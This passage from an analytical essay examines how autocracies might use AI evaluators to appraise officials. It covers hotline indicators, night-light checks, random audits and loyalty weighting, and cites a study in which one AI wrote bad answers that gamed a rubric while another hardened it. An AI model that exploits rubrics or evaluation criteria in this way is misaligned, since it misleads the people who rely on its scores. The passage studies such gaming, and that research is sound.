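Studies of inspections disagree about how much surprise matters. *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reported a trial that randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced visits. The two groups met performance indicators equally well. With so few hospitals, the trial could have missed a moderate difference.

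Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, found that surprise mattered for food businesses in Los Angeles County. When several businesses shared a site, such as a hotel, inspectors often visited more than one on the same day, and some could see the inspector coming. When inspectors visited only one business at a site that day, they found about 8% more violations and 16% more of the most serious ones.

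The difference probably depends on how quickly people can fix what the inspector sees. A cook can wipe a counter or throw out old food within minutes, but a hospital can't retrain its staff the week before a visit. Much of an official's file can also be fixed quickly. A county office that knows the appraisal date can write up a year's missing minutes the week before. An AI evaluator could catch this by copying files on random dates and comparing the copies later. Surprise would matter less for a polluted river, which takes years to clean up.

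### What secrecy costs

Most of this evidence supports choosing at random among known options, which is different from keeping the standard secret. The masked graduates knew both supervisors and the odds. The agent in Ederer and colleagues' model knows both formulas, and the criteria in *Rubric Dropout* came from a fixed list. The Kenyan phone experiment did test secrecy, and hiding the formula made the standard rule's predictions more accurate. But participants had only short periods to work out a hidden formula, while officials would have years.

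Secret criteria make it harder for officials to learn what good conduct is. A county head who loses marks for settling land disputes too quickly, but never finds out why, will handle the next one no better. Officials would also guess at the criteria. Job applicants who knew only that an AI would assess them emphasized their analytical traits, and Chinese officials with ambiguous goals invented their own measures. Officials judged by hidden criteria might therefore aim for a standard that their leaders had not chosen.

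Officials also can't contest a judgment without knowing its basis. An AI evaluator might confuse two people with the same name or treat a forged complaint as real, and the official is often best placed to notice. Without appeals, the leadership would hear about fewer of its evaluator's mistakes. Secrecy would also protect insiders who wanted to favor a friend.

Hidden criteria can also leak, because people have to write them, install the model and review its verdicts, and any of those people could tell an ally or sell the information. Officials without such contacts could try to infer the criteria by comparing the files of colleagues who won promotion. A partial leak may be worse than publication, because only well-connected officials could then game the criteria, and a high score might mostly reflect connections.

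A leadership could instead publish its criteria and try to make them harder to exploit. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one AI system, over several rounds, write bad answers that fully satisfied a rubric while another revised the rubric to catch them. Rubrics revised this way identified the better of two answers 77% of the time, compared with 70% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. But this process can fix only the weaknesses that the first system finds, and officials have far longer to look for others.

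A draw held after the year ends avoids some of these problems. Its result can't leak in advance because it doesn't exist yet, and the leadership can publish all the options beforehand and the reasons for the verdict afterward. But two officials with identical records could get different grades. The township graduates don't seem to have resented the uncertainty. Those in the masked scheme were slightly more likely to say that the civil service was meritocratic and that hard work paid off. However, they answered before they knew whether they would get a permanent post, and someone who lost a promotion because of a draw might feel differently.

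The leadership also has to hold the draw honestly. In an earlier version of their article, Ederer and colleagues showed that a principal who chooses between the two formulas after seeing the results does at least as well as one who tosses a coin. But the principal in their model wants only good work at low cost. Leaders who also wanted to reward loyalty could look at the scores, pick whichever formula favored their allies and claim it was chosen at random. Officials who suspected this would go back to courting the leaders, so the draw would probably have to take place in public.

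## What an autocracy can check the AI's judgment against

Hiding or varying the evaluator may reduce gaming, but leaders can't tell whether it has from the proxy score alone. They also need some evidence of true quality that officials don't control. The most informative experiments had a substitute for true quality: correct answers to the mathematics problems, a survey of people's incomes in Kenya, and, for the township graduates, the opinions of colleagues who had no say in their evaluation.

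Democracies get much of this evidence without planning to. The economist Luis Martinez told VOA in 2022 that journalists and opposition legislators question official figures, and that people can often file freedom of information requests. Undemocratic governments largely lack these checks, he said, so their leaders need other evidence.

### Satellite images

Satellites can measure a country's brightness at night, which rises with economic activity and is hard for a statistics office to fake. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared night lights with official GDP in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. He found that autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies did for the same growth in lights.

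Autocracies might simply have had different kinds of economies, with more output for each unit of light. But the gap remained when Martinez accounted for economic structure and level of development. It was also larger where governments had more to gain from exaggerating, or faced weaker constraints on doing so. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%:

reported growth = 1.35 × true growth

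True growth of 2% would become 2.7% in the official figures. After ten years at those rates, an economy that had grown by 22% would appear to have grown by 31%.

The 35% is an average over many governments, so it doesn't show how much any one province or county exaggerates. Lights are also an imprecise measure of growth. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil found in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* that, for countries with poor national accounts, the best estimate gives about equal weight to official growth and the growth predicted from lights. If the same weights applied to a county that reported 8% growth while its lights implied 4%, the best estimate would be 6%. That gap would give the leadership good reason to investigate the county, but not to dismiss its head.

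Nobody's promotion depended on night lights during the years Martinez studied. If promotions did depend on them, a county head might find it cheaper to install streetlights than to attract a factory. Night lights also can't show whether a county head settled a land dispute fairly.

An autocracy can use cameras to check more specific facts. After a resident of Wuxi complained about rubbish along a riverbank, a drone with image-recognition software located the heaps and sent back their coordinates and area. The manager who described the case in Huanqiu's *AI Helps Make City Governance Smarter* said the whole job, including the cleanup, took less than two hours. A second flight could show whether the rubbish was gone, so the government wouldn't have to rely on a report from the office responsible.

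### Complaints to the 12345 hotline

Residents know much that cameras miss, and Chinese cities collect their complaints through a government hotline, 12345. Beijing's hotline handled 25.8 million requests in 2025, according to the city's *2025 Data Analysis Report on the Beijing 12345 Hotline* (2026). Hotline staff answered most directly and passed 9.4 million to the offices responsible.

Habich-Sobiegalla, Zheng and Pluemmer (2024), in *Temporal governance and accountability costs of Beijing’s digital citizen request system*, traced one complaint. At 10:02 one morning in 2021, a man they call Mr. Wang reported rubbish at a factory gate. The operator chose a category for the problem, the district passed it to a township, and the township acknowledged it at 10:11. Officials inspected the site the next day. After the village cleared it, they phoned Mr. Wang, recorded him saying he was satisfied,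 and added the recording to the file as proof. Finally, hotline staff called him to ask whether anyone had contacted him, whether the problem was solved and how satisfied he was.

Beijing turns these results into three indicators (response, resolution and satisfaction) that count toward officials' evaluations. Each month the city's Party secretary names the ten best and ten worst of 343 subdistricts and towns. Li, Zeng and Liu (2026), in *From Buck-Passing to Rapid Response*, report that the average time to resolve a complaint fell from more than 20 days to fewer than five. They followed the reform from the inside, through 42 interviews and more than 60 hours of observation, and believe it greatly reduced buck-passing between offices.

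But officials can game the hotline's indicators too. One official told Li and colleagues that some offices do a quick fix, get the resident to click "satisfied" and close the case within the seven-day limit, without addressing the cause. Hu, Gong and Zhao found that local officials often address online petitions only for show, to satisfy their superiors. Some offices also set targets for these indicators. In a 2023 plan, Tangqiao subdistrict in Shanghai aimed to resolve at least 97% of complaints and satisfy 93% of callers, partly to help its district into the city's top six.

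Beijing reported a satisfaction rate of 97.7% for 2025. Even if every answer was sincere, a rate that high makes it hard to tell good offices from mediocre ones. A hotline employee told Habich-Sobiegalla and colleagues in an interview that party secretaries complained that only a few decimal points separated the subdistricts and towns.

Callers can game the system too. A subdistrict official said that residents had learned to phrase complaints so that the system classified them as urgent, and a township official said that some people kept repeating the same demand and that each call counted as a new case. An AI evaluator that took every complaint at face value would give anyone with a grudge some influence over an official's career.

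Complaints about officials are harder to investigate fairly. In July 2024 a caller told Guangzhou's hotline that two police officers had given false evidence to a court. Hotline staff forwarded the complaint to the police bureau, which replied that its officers had done nothing wrong. When the caller objected, the staff sent the case back to the same bureau, and the Guangzhou city government (2024) later rejected the caller's application for a review. The police may have been right, but an evaluator that read the hotline's file would find only the bureau's verdict on its own officers.

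Complaints may also fail to reach the top. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, used internal communications between a Chinese monitoring agency and senior officials to study how officials distort what they report upward about online grievances. Complaints clearly still have some effect. Liang (2024) analyzed 238,835 claims on China's largest national online petition platform and found that the government responded more to complaints than to other messages, even when the complaints posed no direct threat to it. A leadership can probably learn a lot about problems like potholes from complaints, but less about bribery.

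AI already reads many of these complaints. In Beijing, software transcribes calls as people speak and suggests answers to the operator. In 2024 the city also began testing a robot that calls people back to ask whether their problem was solved, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Super Intelligent* (2024). In Liaoning province, the Chinese model DeepSeek cut the time for sorting and forwarding a complaint from ten minutes to a few seconds, according to Soon Kueh's *Why Deepseek Appeasing Karens is Key to CCP Stability*. A study Kueh cites found AI services on the hotline websites of only 14 of 36 major cities.

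In these examples, AI handles the calls, but officials are still judged by numbers. An AI evaluator could also read the transcripts. It might detect that an official had pressed Mr. Wang to say he was satisfied, or that people on one street had reported the same blocked drain six times and said they were satisfied each time.

### Inspectors, journalists and courts

Inspectors can visit in person, but local officials often know where they will look. In Xi county, Henan province, officials demanded that weeds along the main roads be cut to about ten centimeters. Standards were especially high on the roads that visiting leaders usually took, while the back lanes stayed filthy. In one village, workers whitewashed and retiled 12 houses along the road and left the rest alone. The Party's discipline commission punished several of the officials responsible (*Six Typical Cases of Formalism and Bureaucratism*,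 2023). The city that oversees Xi county was already making unannounced visits every month, so surprise may not help much if inspectors keep to the main road.

A better method is to choose at random what inspectors see. The Party secretary of Anyang, also in Henan, picks hotline cases at random and phones the callers during meetings with the officials responsible. *Improving the Appraisal of Government Hotlines* (Gu Ping'an and Zhang Chaoben, 2026) reports that after 12 such meetings, daily complaints about the problems covered had fallen by more than 30%. That could mean there were fewer problems or that fewer people bothered to call.

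A leadership could use random checks to test the AI evaluator without investigating everyone. Suppose it chose n officials at random, had a trusted team investigate each one thoroughly, and compared the team's grades with the AI's on the same 100-point scale. If s is the standard deviation of the gap between the two grades, the margin of error for the average gap is roughly:

margin = 2 × s / √n

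With 50 officials and a standard deviation of 10 points, the margin of error would be about 2.8 points. If gaming had inflated scores across a province by 5 points, the leadership would probably notice. Repeating the check every year would show whether the gap was growing, as skeptics of AI judgment expect. But the sample couldn't identify which of the other officials had benefited. The check would also be worthless if the officials learned early that they had been chosen, or if the team wanted the AI to look good.

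Journalists can bring in evidence that nobody in the hierarchy asked for. In 2017 a Beijing resident called the hotline for two weeks about a blocked storm drain, and officials cleared it only after her social media post went viral. Chinese television also has programs in which officials answer the public's complaints. Li Linwei's commentary *Answer the Public's Demands with Real Results* welcomes these programs but warns of promises with no follow-up. They can expose a lazy department but are unlikely to challenge the officials who decide what is broadcast.

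Courts can compel people to produce documents and let both sides question them, so a court's ruling is useful evidence about, for example, a disputed land sale. It is outside evidence only if the judges don't answer to the official concerned. People who complain may also struggle to get the documents they need. In a 2025 case before the Beijing city government, a man had asked for the hotline's records of his own complaints, and the bureau in charge had replied that his request fell outside the disclosure rules.

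### How distortion gets into the evaluator

A leadership would probably calibrate an AI evaluator on past cases, adjusting it until its verdicts matched those that superiors had given, mistakes included. Suppose that these superiors had to decide whether each official was fit for promotion and were right 70% of the time. An evaluator that agreed with them in 90% of cases would look excellent. But if its disagreements had nothing to do with whether the superiors were right, its own accuracy would be:

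0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%

Suppose superiors' yes-or-no verdicts on officials are right 70% of the time, and an AI evaluator agrees with 90% of them. The AI would be right 80% of the time if it disagreed only when the superiors were wrong, but 60% of the time if it disagreed only when they were right. Evaluators like these would all score 90% in a test against past verdicts, so the leadership couldn't tell which was better without some cases in which it had learned the truth by other means, such as a later audit.

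Fear also affects what people write in the records. A clerk who has seen a colleague punished for reporting a failed project may describe the next one as "progressing steadily". An evaluator could understand that phrase and still learn nothing about the project, and it has even less to go on when officials avoid putting things in writing.

Political tests may add a further bias, although they measure models and don't shape them directly. Chinese developers often test their models on two exams, C-Eval and CMMLU, which cover subjects from traffic rules to Party ideology. On a question about the only source of Hong Kong's autonomy, the answer marked correct is authorization by the central government. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, notes that these tests aren't legally binding and seem to come from university researchers, not regulators.

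Passing the Party ideology questions doesn't prove that a model is biased, either. ChatGPT scored higher on them than a Chinese model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, presumably because it had learned the expected answers. The narrower risk for appraisal is that a model trained to treat the official position as correct might discount a village's complaint about a national policy, or mark a county head down for honestly reporting that the policy had failed.

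### Whether AI deepens a leader's false picture

Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI can make an autocrat's decisions worse by reinforcing the regime's own ideology and fantasies. In their account, AI systems everywhere pick up biases from their data, but leaders in an autocracy are less likely to notice the bias and have more trouble correcting it.

With an AI evaluator, the spiral might begin when leaders promote officials who send good news. The evaluator then learns from those officials' files as examples of success, so it gives higher scores to files full of good news. Other officials notice and report more good news. After a few rounds, the leaders might have a confident, consistent and mistaken view of their counties, confirmed by an evaluator that looks impartial.

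The political scientist Eddie Yang independently reached a similar conclusion in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. Yang argues that more repression makes AI worse, because people who live under repression change their behavior, which leaves less useful information in the data AI learns from. Farrell wrote in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023) that his own essay had offered "plausibility claims", whereas Yang had tested specific hypotheses against quantitative data.

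The mechanism is clearest in censorship. People who fear punishment say less about politics, or use puns and coded phrases, so algorithms have fewer training examples of what censors want to remove (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Suppose 200 of every 10,000 messages openly criticized local officials. If a crackdown silenced nine critics in ten and half of the rest switched to coded phrases, only 10 open criticisms would remain.

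Yang's argument is about controlling the public, so it carries over only partly to appraising officials. A modern language model has learned what criticism looks like from text written all over the world. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and a co-author point out that data from democracies is valuable to AI that autocracies use for repression. An AI evaluator could therefore recognize a complaint about a county head even if it had seen few from that province. But foreign data doesn't contain what the county's own clerks and villagers decided not to say. Better models may largely make up for a shortage of local examples without recovering the information that people there withheld.

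### Looking for contradictions

The main reply to this pessimism is that subordinates rarely control every source. Leaders already get conflicting accounts, but hardly anyone has time to compare them all. A model could compare them, and might find, for example, that a town had reported a new factory at a site that was dark every night.

Some offices already share the necessary data. In January 2024 the hotline in Yueyang, a city in Hunan province, supplied 33,642 items to the Party's inspection office and other bodies, according to the hotline center's monthly bulletin (2024). Gu and Zhang, who work at the Central Party School, want hotlines to cross-check data from many sources. But they find that local departments still don't share enough, so records from hotlines, neighborhood patrols and petitions sit in separate systems, which keeps an AI evaluator from comparing them.

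When sources contradict each other, the evaluator can tell that something is wrong but not who is lying, so it also needs a rule for deciding which source to believe. If it always trusted official statistics over villagers' complaints, it would reject true complaints whenever the statistics were false. And if everyone is afraid to mention a failure, the sources will agree and the evaluator won't detect it.

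Leaders also have to decide how much inconsistency justifies an investigation. Lian's *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes this as a dilemma for any government that uses AI to predict threats, because a low threshold catches more innocent people and a high one misses more real threats. More data doesn't remove the choice. When appraising officials, leaders without outside evidence would have to choose a threshold without knowing how many honest officials they had accused or how many forgers they had missed.

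This reply also assumes that the leadership wants to know. After the Soviet Union's 1937 census gave an unwelcome result, the government had the officials in charge executed. People who expect similar treatment won't build an evaluator that reports contradictions, or won't pass on its reports. Comparing sources is therefore more likely to work when leaders want accurate news about their subordinates, as they often do about rubbish and roads, than when the bad news is about the leaders' own policies.

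### When loyalty is one of the criteria

Gaming is harder to distinguish from compliance when the leadership also wants loyalty, as the Chinese Communist Party does when it tells appraisers to judge "Party spirit". If a county head quotes the leader's speeches in every report because the evaluator rewards it, the leadership may have got what it wanted. Even insincere public obedience is useful to a ruler, because it shows other people that everyone obeys.

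An ordinary indicator can become a test of loyalty. A bureau chief in Beijing told Li and colleagues that "citizen contentment was now a direct measure of our loyalty". An official who hurries to satisfy callers for that reason is doing what the leadership wants. An official who pesters callers into saying they are satisfied may look just as loyal, but has deceived the leadership about whether the callers' problems were fixed.

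A display of loyalty counts as gaming only if the leadership wants more than the display itself. If it wants officials who would stand by it in a crisis, quoting speeches is weak evidence, because opportunists can do it as easily as believers. An AI evaluator would struggle to tell the two apart, and checking its judgment against night lights or hotline calls would not help, so the leadership might not find out which officials were loyal until a crisis came.

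Rewarding loyalty can also damage the evidence about everything else. Suppose two county heads each have a cracked dike. One reports the crack, although the dike was a national showpiece, and the other hides it and praises the project. The table gives invented marks out of ten and combines them using two different weights for loyalty.

| County head | Conduct | Displayed loyalty | Score with 20% on loyalty | Score with 50% on loyalty |
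|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the crack | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Hides the crack | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 7.0 |

The leadership promotes the honest county head as long as loyalty has less than 37.5% of the weight. Above that, it promotes the one who hid the crack, and other officials learn to hide theirs. The evaluator would have correctly applied the weights the leadership chose, but the leadership would know less about its dikes than before.

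The theoretical model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* suggests why a ruler might keep giving loyalty more weight. Repression reduces the immediate threat to the ruler but makes losing power more dangerous later. The ruler then values loyalty more and competence less, which makes serious policy mistakes more likely. The model isn't about AI, but a ruler in that position could rewrite an AI evaluator's criteria in an afternoon, whereas replacing thousands of human appraisers would take years.
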